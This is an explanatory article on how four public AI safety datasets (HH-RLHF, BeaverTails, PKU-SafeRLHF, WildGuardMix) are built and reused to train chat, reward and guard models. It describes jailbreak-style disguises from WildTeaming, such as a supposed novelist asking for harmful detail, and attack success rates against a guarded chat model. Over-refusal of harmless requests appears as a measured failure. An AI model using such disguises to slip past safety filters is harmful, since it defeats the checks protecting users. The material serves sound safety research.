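# Reuse of a Few Public Safety Datasets in Aligning Open Language Models

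## Preference data, guard models and the question of reuse

A safety dataset for language models is a collection of prompts, usually with responses, in which people or other models have marked what is harmful. Developers use these datasets to train chat models to refuse harmful requests and to train guard models, which are separate classifiers that judge whether a prompt or a response is harmful. Groups that release models whose weights anyone can download often rely on public datasets, and four of these appear repeatedly.

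HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, records conversations in which crowdworkers picked between two model responses at each turn. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was created. BeaverTails, built at Peking University, marks question-answer pairs as safe or unsafe and ranks the answers to each question (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *BeaverTails*). PKU-SafeRLHF, a related dataset from the same university, does both and also grades severity (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024, *PKU-SafeRLHF*). WildGuardMix, from the Allen Institute for AI and two universities, has labels for harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024, *WILDGUARD*).

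WildGuardMix is a classification dataset with no preference pairs, while HH-RLHF is a preference dataset. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF contain both classification and preference labels, so they can be used both to train guard models and for preference training.

### Training a chat model

After pretraining, a language model continues text. Given a question about the capital of France, it may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Lambert (2025) uses this example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to explain why a second round of training exists. That round usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer gives the model prompts with good responses and trains it to predict each response word by word.

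In an invented example, a user asks a model, "How can I read my sister's diary without her noticing?" Response A declines and suggests asking the sister what is wrong. Response B advises waiting until she goes out and putting the diary back at the same angle. Supervised fine-tuning on A makes A's words more probable after that prompt. This training doesn't use B, so the training signal doesn't indicate that A is better than B.

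A preference pair supplies that comparison with two responses to one prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Here, A is chosen and B is rejected. Much of the appeal is that people find it easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good one. But as Lambert points out, "chosen" means only better than the alternative, so if both responses had been versions of B, one would still have been marked chosen.

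To turn such choices into a training signal, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of pairwise comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$. The score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is $r(x,y)$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number $z$ to a value between 0 and 1. If $y_1$ scores 2 and $y_2$ scores 0, the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$ is about 0.88. If the scores are equal, it is 0.5.

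A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score $r$. Training adjusts it to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible under the formula. In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chat model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the chat model towards responses that score well.

The probability in the formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. Preference pairs alone can therefore train a reward model to score A above B, but they can't determine the score at which a response counts as safe.

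### DPO

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, removes the need for a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the goal of ordinary RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without drifting far from the starting model. This problem has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly drifting is penalized, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

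Read backwards, the solution gives the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry subtracts one reward from another, so the prompt term cancels and this loss remains:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log \rho_w - \log \rho_l)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}_D$ is the average over it. In each pair, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model being trained has parameters $\theta$ and gives response $y$ probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. A frozen reference model, normally a copy from before this stage, gives it probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The ratio $\rho_w$ is $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$, and $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for $y_l$. The positive number $\beta$ sets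 how strongly the loss penalizes drift from the reference model, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from above. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss.

At the start, the two models give the same probabilities, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss on the diary pair is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the loss falls to 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$. Only the labels indicate which response is better, so if someone had swapped them, the same change would have raised the loss to 0.76, and training would have pushed the model towards the advice on angles.

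Rafailov and colleagues remarked that in practice one would like to reuse public preference datasets rather than generate new responses and collect new judgments. DPO made this easy because the only feedback it needs is a fixed set of preference pairs. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) proposes a refinement but still treats DPO's objective as the foundation of modern preference training. For frontier models, preference training has become one of several stages, and according to Lambert, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers takes a growing share of the computing.

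### Guard models and F1

A guard model needs no pairs. It needs texts with safety labels, and the standard training loss is binary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(t,\,s)\sim D}\big[\,s \log p_\phi(t) + (1-s)\log\big(1-p_\phi(t)\big)\big]$$

Here $D$ is a set of labelled texts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is again the average over $D$. The text $t$ may be a prompt alone or a prompt with its response. The label $s$ is 1 for harmful and 0 for safe, and $p_\phi(t)$ is the probability that $t$ is harmful according to the guard, which has parameters $\phi$. If the guard gives the diary question with response B a probability of 0.9 and the label is "harmful", the loss is 0.11. If an annotator clicked "safe" by mistake, the loss is 2.30, and training moves the guard's prediction towards the wrong label.

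A safety verdict depends on which text is judged. A guard that sees only the diary question might reasonably flag it. BeaverTails annotators judge the question and answer together, so the same question followed by response A is safe, because the answer removes the risk. WildGuard, the guard model that Rao and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix, gives separate verdicts on prompt, response and refusal. Refusal needs its own verdict because a model can fail the user without saying anything harmful, for example by refusing to explain how to kill a Python process. This is over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request that resembles a harmful one.

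BeaverTails has both harmlessness rankings and safety labels, and Ji and colleagues used both to train a "cost model", a reward model for harm. Its loss combines a Bradley-Terry term on the rankings with a term that uses the labels to push scores above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones. The second term gives the scores a fixed threshold, which rankings alone can't provide. On test data the model put 95.6% of answers on the right side of zero but ordered only 74.4% of pairs correctly.

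The usual score for a guard model is F1. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful, recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In the PKU-SafeRLHF tests of 2024, Ji and colleagues measured a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.59 and an F1 of 0.71 for Meta's first Llama Guard. OpenAI's moderation service had a precision of 0.96, a recall of 0.05 and an F1 of 0.10, which means its flags were nearly always right but it missed about 95% of the harmful content. The dataset's labels determined what counted as harmful, so the F1 scores can only be as reliable as those labels.

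### Prompts, responses, labels and test splits

Reusing a dataset can mean copying any of four things. A dataset derived from an earlier one often copies some of them and replaces the rest.

BeaverTails reuses opening questions from an earlier Anthropic collection of red-teaming prompts, which people write to draw harmful responses from a model, and pairs them with newly generated answers labelled by annotators. Parts of WildGuardMix come from the same collection and from HH-RLHF. Relabelling does not fill gaps in the original prompts, so if nobody wrote one about reading a partner's messages, the new labels will not add that topic. Coverage can also be uneven within a dataset. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) found that in HH-RLHF the words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness half, and "American" and "young" more often in the helpfulness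 half, so anyone who copies prompts from only one half also copies its slant.

Reused responses reflect the style of the model that wrote them. The answers in BeaverTails came from Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, at settings that favoured variety and sometimes produced garbled text. A guard model trained on them learns to recognise harmful text as Alpaca writes it. Lambert reports that preference training works best when the paired responses come from the model being trained or a close relative, and an old public dataset doesn't contain such responses.

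Reusing a preference dataset also reuses its labelling errors. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers use their own sense of what is harmful, and when Anthropic researchers labelled about 320 test items themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A correct label can also mislead when it is reused for a different purpose. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of the chosen responses in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. They judged 43.7% harmful and another 44.5% unhelpful, mostly nonsense or failures to understand, which left 11.8% that they found acceptable. They did not dispute the crowdworkers' rankings, and most of the harmful responses may well have been the less harmful of two, as the task required. The problem arises when a later user takes "chosen" to mean "safe". A common recipe encourages this by running supervised fine-tuning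 on the chosen responses before DPO. Fine-tuning ignores the comparison, so the model learns to imitate the chosen response even when it was only the less harmful of two.

A test split is the part of a dataset that its makers set aside for scoring models. Copying it can hide the other faults, because when the test is drawn from the same prompts under the same labelling rule, it has the same gaps and the same mistakes count as correct. For example, in the 2024 comparison by Rao and colleagues, BeaverDam, a guard model trained on BeaverTails, had an F1 of 89.9 (out of 100) on the BeaverTails test, above GPT-4's 86.1. On responses from HarmBench, a held-out source, meaning a dataset that supplied none of its training examples, BeaverDam scored only 58.4. GPT-4 scored 86.1 there too, so HarmBench isn't harder for every judge. BeaverDam reached 83.6 on another outside test.

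### The question

The case for sharing alignment data is strong. Bai and colleagues, who released HH-RLHF, argued that such data should be a public good because safety research needs collaboration and results that others can check, and sharing data is the easiest way to get both. A small group that cannot afford its own annotators can train on the same pairs as everyone else and compare results directly.

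Reusing the same datasets may produce the same faults in many models. This matters most where one model is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose a chat model and the guard in front of it each miss 5% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, both fail on one harmful request in 400. If both learned from the same wrong labels, the figure could be as high as one in 20. Error correlation is how much more often two models are wrong on the same input than they would be if their errors were independent.

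Rao and colleagues attacked the open chat model Tulu-2 with 2,000 disguised harmful prompts. The attacks succeeded 79.8% of the time without a filter and 2.4% of the time with WildGuard as a filter, so WildGuard let through about 3% of the attacks that got past the model. They also tested a version of Tulu-2 safety-trained on WildJailbreak, a collection built with the same attack generator as WildGuardMix. Attacks on this version succeeded 2.3% of the time without a filter. If the model's and the filter's errors were independent, adding WildGuard would lower the rate to about 0.07%. The measured rate was 0.7%, ten times as high, though this excess is hard to explain.

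That excess may reflect a blind spot from shared data, but MD-Judge, a guard model from another group, also shows one. Its measured rate was 1.9%, compared with the 0.7% expected under independence. Some prompts are probably hard for any model, and because GPT-4 did the grading, a few grading mistakes could account for many of the 14 remaining successful attacks. Separating the effect of shared data from that of hard inputs requires scoring models trained on different data on the same items.

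## How the four datasets were made

BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, two datasets used to train guard models, both include prompts from the same few hundred American crowdworkers, whom Anthropic paid to provoke its chatbots. The labels have less in common, since 70 contracted annotators labelled BeaverTails and GPT-4 labelled most of WildGuardMix.

### HH-RLHF

Bai and colleagues recruited workers in the United States through the freelance platforms Mechanical Turk and Upwork. A worker wrote a message to a model, read two replies, picked one and continued the conversation from it. Each conversation produced about four comparisons. In the helpfulness half of the dataset, workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the better reply. In the harmlessness half, they tried to get the model to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and picked the more harmful reply. The public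 release reverses the harmlessness choices, so "chosen" marks the reply the worker did not pick.

Bai and colleagues let workers judge harm for themselves, hoping that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked one. They selected workers for their writing because they expected people who wrote interesting conversations to judge replies well too. About 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the early data, and the researchers read samples of their conversations to decide whom to keep. They also tried having workers review each other, but agreement proved a poor guide to quality because workers who raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores. The researchers calculated their own agreement with the crowdworkers, which was 63%, only afterwards and didn't use it to filter anyone out.

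Workers could also show how strongly they preferred a reply. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

Nearly all the replies came from models with 52 billion parameters, in three batches. The first batch came from a model that Anthropic had trained to act as if every conversation followed a set of helpful, honest and harmless example dialogues. It supplied 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. For the second batch, the model wrote several replies, usually 16, and a reward model picked the best ones to show to the worker. This added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 for harmlessness. The third batch came from models trained with RLHF and added 22,000 comparisons, all for helpfulness. The public release has 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs, somewhat more than the three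 batches combined.

By these counts, only about a quarter of the comparisons are about harmlessness, and about 95% of those contain responses from a model that had no preference training. This probably helps explain why Chehbouni and colleagues found so few of the chosen responses acceptable.

Red-teaming workers also continued each conversation from the more harmful reply, so the later pairs of replies come after the assistant has already misbehaved. Bai and colleagues thought this was useful for exploring bad behaviour but not ideal for teaching good behaviour, and advised others to have workers continue from the better reply.

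Later datasets borrow heavily from a companion collection in the same repository. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes this collection of 38,961 red-teaming conversations, or attacks, by 324 workers. The models they attacked ranged from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters and had different amounts of safety training. After each attack, the worker rated its success from 0 to 4. Anthropic trained its harmlessness reward models on comparisons from some of these attacks, so the collection probably shares many conversations with the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF.

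About 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. Some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term for a particular group, starting with a particular letter, and changed only the group and the letter. Mechanical Turk paid them by the task, so reusing a template was a sensible way to earn money.

To find out whether people agree on what a successful attack is, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

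$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of rater pairs that agree, and $P_e$ is the share that would agree if everyone labelled at random with the same overall frequencies. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If half of all labels are "harmful" and raters agree 75% of the time, kappa is 0.5.

Kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.32 for the success ratings when the original worker was counted as a fourth rater. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and also leaving out the original worker raised it to 0.55. Anthropic also didn't know whether its workers had the expertise to tell real instructions for making a drug from invented ones, so they could have mistaken a confident but useless answer for a dangerous one.

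### BeaverTails

Ji and colleagues began with more than 28,000 questions from Anthropic's red-teaming collection and from Safety-Prompts, which another group had compiled to assess Chinese language models. They kept only the first question of each conversation and added context to questions that were too short or incomplete. They call the Anthropic questions "meticulously crafted", but workers had produced some of them from a template.

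BeaverTails came out in two sizes. The smaller release has 30,207 question-answer pairs, each labelled by one annotator. The larger one, which most descriptions of the dataset refer to, has 333,963 labelled pairs, but only 99,734 of these are distinct. The distinct pairs come from 16,851 prompts and have on average a little over three labels each, from different annotators.

Training on all 333,963 rows therefore shows the model the same text several times, sometimes with opposite labels. This isn't necessarily bad for a guard model. If two of three annotators marked an answer unsafe, cross-entropy loss on those three rows is lowest when the guard assigns a two-thirds probability to "unsafe", so training on the disagreement makes the guard less certain. Keeping one randomly chosen row per pair loses that information and, in this example, selects the minority label a third of the time.

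The annotators worked for AIJet Data, a labelling company. It tested about 200 candidates and kept 70, all of whom had matched the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a screening test. The researchers still rejected every batch they inspected in the first two weeks. At first, annotators judged the safety of an answer and ranked it against others in a single step. They disagreed with the researchers about what a harmless answer to a harmful question looks like, whether a wrong answer can be harmless, and how an assistant should treat topics such as gun control.

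Ji and colleagues then split the annotation task into two stages. In the first, an annotator checked the question and answer together against 14 harm categories, such as privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse. The pair was labeled safe only if it posed no risk in any category. In the second, annotators saw several answers to one question, with their safety labels, and ranked them separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Agreement in quality checks rose from 60–70% to around 90% over two months, and Ji and colleagues credit much of that rise to asking a yes-or-no question about each harm category. They accepted a batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels in a sample from it.

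The written guidelines are far more specific than anything Anthropic gave its workers. An answer counts as unsafe if it doesn't rebut or discourage a prejudiced claim in the question. A false answer counts as unsafe only if it concerns safety, law or morality, so an invented account of a Ukrainian election is safe, but bad advice about eating salt is not. On political topics, a strong opinion counts as unsafe and a neutral summary of both sides as safe.

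BeaverTails ranks answers separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. In the harmlessness ranking, a flat refusal counts as safe, but an answer that adds advice or explains the law counts as safer. In the helpfulness ranking, annotators ignore law and morality, so the more practical of two plans for a crime ranks higher. A developer who used only the helpfulness rankings would therefore reward good criminal advice. Ji and colleagues intended people to train on both rankings.

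Some of the rules reflect where the annotators worked. The guidelines classify encouraging users to join demonstrations as violence and incitement, alongside arson and street shootings. An "unsafe" label on such an answer is therefore correct under the dataset's rules, though an American auditor might call it a mistake. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators' similar cultural backgrounds may narrow the preferences in the data.

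Annotators agreed on 81.68% of safety labels, 62.39% of helpfulness preferences and 60.91% of harmlessness preferences. Because 55% of the labels are "unsafe", the agreement on safety corresponds to a kappa of about 0.63, well above the 0.32 for Anthropic's attack ratings. Agreement on preferences was close to the 63% for HH-RLHF. Detailed guidelines seem to have helped annotators decide whether an answer is harmful, but not which of two answers is less harmful.

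The harmlessness figure is strange, though. The guidelines require every safe answer to rank above every unsafe one, so they already determine the ranking of any pair with one of each. If a quarter of the pairs were like that and annotators agreed on all of them, the figure would imply that they agreed on fewer than half of the rest, which is less than chance. One possible explanation is that different annotators ranked the same answers using different safety labels.

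### PKU-SafeRLHF

Models wrote most of the prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF. Alpaca3-70B, which Ji and colleagues had made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3, wrote 63.6% of the 44,600 prompts, and the public model WizardLM-30B-Uncensored wrote another 14.0%. For each of 19 harm categories, the team wrote safety guidelines and 30 example prompts. It then instructed the model to write three questions that broke a guideline, in increasing order of severity.

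Alpaca3-70B also lengthened prompts by adding a made-up reason for asking. In one example, it added a complaint about treatment fees to the start of a question about secretly discharging industrial wastewater into rivers. The average prompt is 28.1 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 18.5 in BeaverTails.

The remaining 22.4%, about 10,000 prompts, may include questions from BeaverTails. Rao and colleagues report that a test set from the same Peking University project, SafeRLHF, shares its prompts with BeaverTails.

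Three small models wrote the responses, the original Alpaca-7B and two successors that the team fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Llama 3 on the same instructions. For each prompt, a model wrote one response and then ten more. A program picked the three of those ten that least resembled the first response, discarded any garbled ones and paired the first with one of the remainder, chosen at random. Ji and colleagues found 32% less garbled or unclear text than in BeaverTails. They chose small models partly so that academic groups could run experiments on a single machine, and they avoided ready-made chat models because the training of those models isn't public. As a result, even this 2024 dataset mostly shows how lightly trained models misbehave.

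The annotation team was smaller than for BeaverTails, at 28 people, because GPT-4 took over part of the work. It read each question and answer and recommended labels with explanations, which the annotator considered before choosing a label. GPT-4 also made the first quality check, on 20% of each batch, and the batch went back for relabelling if fewer than 80% of the checked labels passed. Human inspectors then checked 10%, with a threshold of 85%, and researchers made a last check of 5% to 10% with a similar threshold. This arrangement reduced the load on human inspectors, who had become the main bottleneck in the BeaverTails project, but it also used lower thresholds than the 90% required for BeaverTails.

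Ji and colleagues published agreement rates for every pairing of roles:

| | Crowdworker | Quality control team | Project manager | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.3% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 86.2% |
| Crowdworker | | 85.1% | 84.9% | 83.8% |
| Quality control team | | | 86.1% | 85.6% |
| Project manager | | | | 88.2% |

GPT-4 agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Ji and colleagues credit the joint process with greater consistency than BeaverTails achieved, and the agreement figures are slightly higher. But the crowdworkers didn't judge independently of GPT-4. If they adopted its suggestions when unsure, some of their agreement with GPT-4 merely reflects those suggestions. They can't have copied every suggestion, since they still disagreed with GPT-4 on almost 18% of cases. The greater risk is systematic label noise. If GPT-4 misjudges a certain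 kind of content, it can mislead the annotator and then approve the wrong label at inspection, leaving only the human spot checks to catch the mistake.

The severity levels are the dataset's main addition. Minor harm causes slight discomfort, breaks no law and needs no outside help. Moderate harm may injure or even kill individuals and requires professionals or the government to step in. Severe harm affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair. One of the guidelines' own examples seems to contradict these definitions. A response advises a pupil to lure a schoolmate into an alley and beat him with an iron rod. The guidelines class this as minor because the injuries are unlikely to be life-threatening, although such an attack is plainly illegal. A guard model trained to predict severity would learn from labels that follow either the definition or the example,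 depending on the annotator.

The 19 categories only partly match the 14 in BeaverTails. National security, copyright and environmental damage are new, while BeaverTails' "controversial topics" and "misinformation" have no direct counterpart among the 19. Public protest still counts as a possible harm, and the guidelines give an organized, unauthorized protest of medium size as an example of moderate harm to public order. Anyone who merges the two datasets can combine the safe and unsafe labels fairly easily, but would need a mapping between the categories, which neither paper provides.

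The dataset has 265,000 question-answer pairs with safety labels and 166,800 comparisons. Annotators compared two responses to a prompt for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and also gave an overall preference weighing both. As with HH-RLHF, the preferred response can be unsafe. In one published example, both responses explain how to break into a government database and are labeled "severe", but annotators still judged one more harmless.

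### WildGuardMix

Rao and colleagues built a training set of 86,759 items to train WildGuard to detect harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. Of these items, 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with responses. About 87% of the items have synthetic prompts (written by models). The rest have prompts from real users (about 2%) or prompts that crowdworkers wrote for earlier datasets (about 11%).

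The synthetic data is either direct or adversarial. To get direct harmful prompts, the team divided harm into 13 subcategories, such as cyberattacks, copyright violations and social stereotypes, and listed narrow topics under each. GPT-4 then wrote specific, realistic requests on each topic, and the team removed near-duplicates. To help prevent over-refusal, the team also had GPT-4 write harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about the safest way to strike a match.

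For the adversarial prompts, the researchers used WildTeaming, a system that collects tricks from real attempts to get around chatbots' safeguards and applies them to plain requests. A question about harming someone might become a long message from a supposed novelist who needs realistic detail. The system also disguised harmless requests this way, so that a guard can't treat the disguise alone as proof of bad intent.

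The team sent each prompt to a group of models, including GPT-3.5, small chat models and Dolphin models, with an added sentence that told the model either to comply or to refuse. This produced refusals of harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones, both of which are rare in ordinary chat logs. GPT-4 wrote some harder cases of the kinds that an early version of the guard had got wrong, such as answers that begin with a warning and then help anyway.

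GPT-4 then labelled the responses from these models for all three tasks, and the researchers reclassified items whose labels didn't match what they had asked the model to do. People also labelled 500 items as a check, and their majority vote agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of prompt-harm labels, 95% of refusal labels and 82% of response-harm labels. The response-harm figure is weaker than it looks, because at most about 30% of responses in the main part of the training set comply with a harmful request. If the checked items were similar, marking every response safe would have matched the majority vote around 70% of the time.

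Real users' prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two large public logs of conversations with chatbots. OpenAI's moderation service labeled them as harmful or benign. These labels are a weak point because the service missed nearly all the harmful content in PKU-SafeRLHF and probably labeled some harmful prompts benign here too. The effect is limited, since only 944 prompts in the training set have a "benign" label from this source.

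Three annotators from the Prolific platform labelled each prompt and response in the test split, and the majority decided the label. The researchers dropped items on which no two annotators agreed, which could happen because "unsure" was an option. Agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was 0.72 for refusal, 0.55 for prompt harm and 0.50 for response harm. Response harm has the lowest kappa even though annotators must have agreed on roughly 86% of those labels. Only about one response in six is harmful, so raters would often agree by chance. Raw agreement rates are therefore hard to compare across datasets. BeaverTails' annotators had a higher kappa for harmful answers (0.63), though they had detailed guidelines and no adversarial prompts to deal with.

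The test split has a little under 1,800 distinct pairs of prompt and response. Rao and colleagues describe it as having 5,299 items, which is the number of labels. Each pair can have three labels, one for each task.

GPT-4 also influenced the test labels. In a final step, the researchers ran it on the test split and rechecked the items where it disagreed with the annotators. This catches some errors with little effort, but it misses any that GPT-4 and the annotators shared. Since GPT-4 labelled most of the training data, a guard model that has learned GPT-4's mistakes may lose fewer points for them than it should.

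### What the datasets share

Rao and colleagues account for every prompt that WildGuardMix took from Anthropic's data. There are 9,491 of them, the whole of the crowdworker-written part, and they arrived by four routes:

| Route into WildGuardMix | Prompts |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness half | 6,000 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness half | 149 |
| HH-RLHF, by way of Nvidia's Aegis safety dataset | 3,099 |
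| Red-teaming collection, by way of Safety-Tuned Llamas | 243 |

Most of these are ordinary requests for help, which serve as examples of harmless prompts. If all the Aegis prompts came from red-teaming, which seems likely, 3,491 of the 86,759 training items (about 4%) derive from Anthropic's red-teaming work. GPT-4 relabeled all of them. They are prompts without responses, so WildGuard learned nothing about harmful responses or refusals directly from HH-RLHF.

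BeaverTails draws much more on the red-teaming collection. The exact share is unknown because Ji and colleagues don't report what proportion of the questions came from Safety-Prompts. Anthropic's 38,961 attacks could have supplied all 28,000 questions, and the BeaverTails paper credits only the people who wrote those attacks when it explains how the questions came about. An outsider could estimate the share by matching questions against the original collection, although the added context would hide some matches.

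This overlap also affects how test results should be interpreted. A guard trained on WildGuardMix has seen prompts from the Aegis training set, so the Aegis test set isn't a held-out source for it. BeaverTails is less clear because some of its test questions may match red-teaming prompts in WildGuardMix, but the answers and labels are new.

GPT-4 labelled most of the WildGuardMix training set and helped label and inspect PKU-SafeRLHF. Models trained on these two datasets could therefore share GPT-4's mistakes, even though the datasets have few if any training prompts in common. HH-RLHF and BeaverTails share many opening questions, but separate groups of people labelled them under very different rules.

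| Dataset | Year | Size | Label type | Origin of labels | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | 160,800 training pairs, 8,552 test pairs | Preference pairs | US crowdworkers | MIT |
| BeaverTails | 2023 | 333,963 labels on 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs; 361,903 comparisons for each of two criteria | Safety labels in 14 categories; preference pairs | 70 contracted annotators | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
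| PKU-SafeRLHF | 2024 | 265,000 question-answer pairs; 166,800 comparisons | Safety labels in 19 categories, with severity; preference pairs | 28 annotators, with GPT-4 | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| WildGuardMix | 2024 | 86,759 training items; 5,299 test labels | Prompt harm, response harm, refusal | Mostly GPT-4 (training); three annotators per item (test) | Terms-of-use agreement planned |

HH-RLHF has an MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including in commercial products, as long as copies keep the copyright and licence notice. The *Anthropic HH-RLHF* entry on AIKosh, the Indian government's dataset portal, also lists this licence. Rao and colleagues planned to make people agree to terms of use before they could access WildGuardMix, because someone could also use the data to produce harmful content.

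CC BY-NC 4.0, the Creative Commons licence on both Peking University datasets, lets people copy, adapt and share the data if they give credit. It rules out uses "primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". A university can train a guard model on BeaverTails and publish the results. A company training the same guard for a product it sells would need separate permission, unless copyright law in its country allows the training. It is less clear whether the company could use a guard released by the university in that product, because the licence covers the data and doesn't mention models.

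The stricter terms don't apply to the original questions, which Ji and colleagues took from collections under the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences. Both licences permit commercial use, so a company can still get the same questions from Anthropic's repository, but it would have to generate and label the answers itself.

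## Use in fine-tuning chat models and training reward models

HH-RLHF is the oldest of the four datasets, and its MIT licence puts few limits on its use. When Chehbouni and colleagues audited it in 2024, it had more than 1,000 citations, and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, listed more than 200 models trained on it.

These counts are only a rough guide to how much the dataset has shaped the models people use. A paper can cite a dataset without training anything on it. The model count includes only models whose uploaders chose to list the dataset, and it gives a student's experiment the same weight as a popular chatbot. It also misses indirect use, because someone who fine-tunes a model on a large public mixture will usually list only the mixture, even if part of it came from HH-RLHF.

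### Research papers

Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 papers that cite Bai and colleagues to see why people cite the dataset. They chose the papers Google Scholar ranked as most relevant, which favours well-cited work. Fewer than half were about safety. Most either used HH-RLHF to test general methods of learning from preferences or cited it as background. They report these two uses together, so it isn't clear from the survey how many of the 100 papers trained a model on the data.

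A typical methods paper trains models on the same preference pairs with an old and a new technique and compares the results. Nobody needs to deploy those models, and a mislabelled pair affects both techniques. But the choice of dataset can still influence which techniques become popular, because a technique does well in this comparison partly by reproducing the choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers.

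*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, keeping 10% of the pairs for validation. It then used harmlessness prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF to test whether its method worked on unfamiliar data. These prompts may resemble the training data, because PKU-SafeRLHF may include BeaverTails questions written by workers for Anthropic, which also created HH-RLHF.

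A dataset's popularity can be a reason to use it again. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compares reward models trained on four public preference datasets, and it includes HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF partly because earlier work used them often. Reusing popular datasets makes results easier to compare, but it also means that a dataset can stay in use without anyone reassessing its quality.

Chehbouni and colleagues found a similar habit in how papers discuss results. Bai and colleagues had described a possible trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness as a limitation of their data, but half of the surveyed papers mention such a trade-off, generally as a consequence of making models safer. Chehbouni and colleagues think some of the trade-off comes from oversimplified objectives and poor data. If so, better data would reduce it.

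### The wider choice of datasets

Developers have other datasets to choose from. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi et al., 2024) reviews 144 open datasets, published between June 2018 and mid-December 2024, for evaluating or improving the safety of language models. It therefore describes the field as it stood two years ago.

Far fewer of the 144 datasets were suited to training, since researchers had made 112 of them purely for evaluation. Only six consisted of examples of good conversations created specifically for training, and one of those, WildJailbreak, comes from the same attack generator as WildGuardMix. The share of new datasets that reused existing data also rose, from 10 of 43 in 2023 to 34 of 59 in 2024. QHarm, one of the datasets that reused data, comes entirely from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF.

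Röttger and colleagues found two large gaps in coverage. Of the datasets, 113 were only in English and another 10 were only in Chinese. Very few recorded natural use of language models, and about half were hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them. Replacing one popular English dataset with another will probably leave both gaps in place.

Röttger and colleagues' review also examined how developers use these datasets when they release a model. It covered the 50 models ranked highest in July 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. These models came from 29 releases. Developers published safety test results for 16 of the releases, and 13 of those included results on at least one open dataset. The 13 releases used only 14 open datasets in total, and six of the datasets were used in just one release each. Three releases included results on Anthropic's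 red-teaming collection.

These figures cover testing and show little about training. Röttger and colleagues list Phi-3 among three releases with safety results only on proprietary data, but Microsoft used public preference datasets to train it. Finding out whether a model was trained on a dataset requires reading the developer's account of its training.

### Reward models

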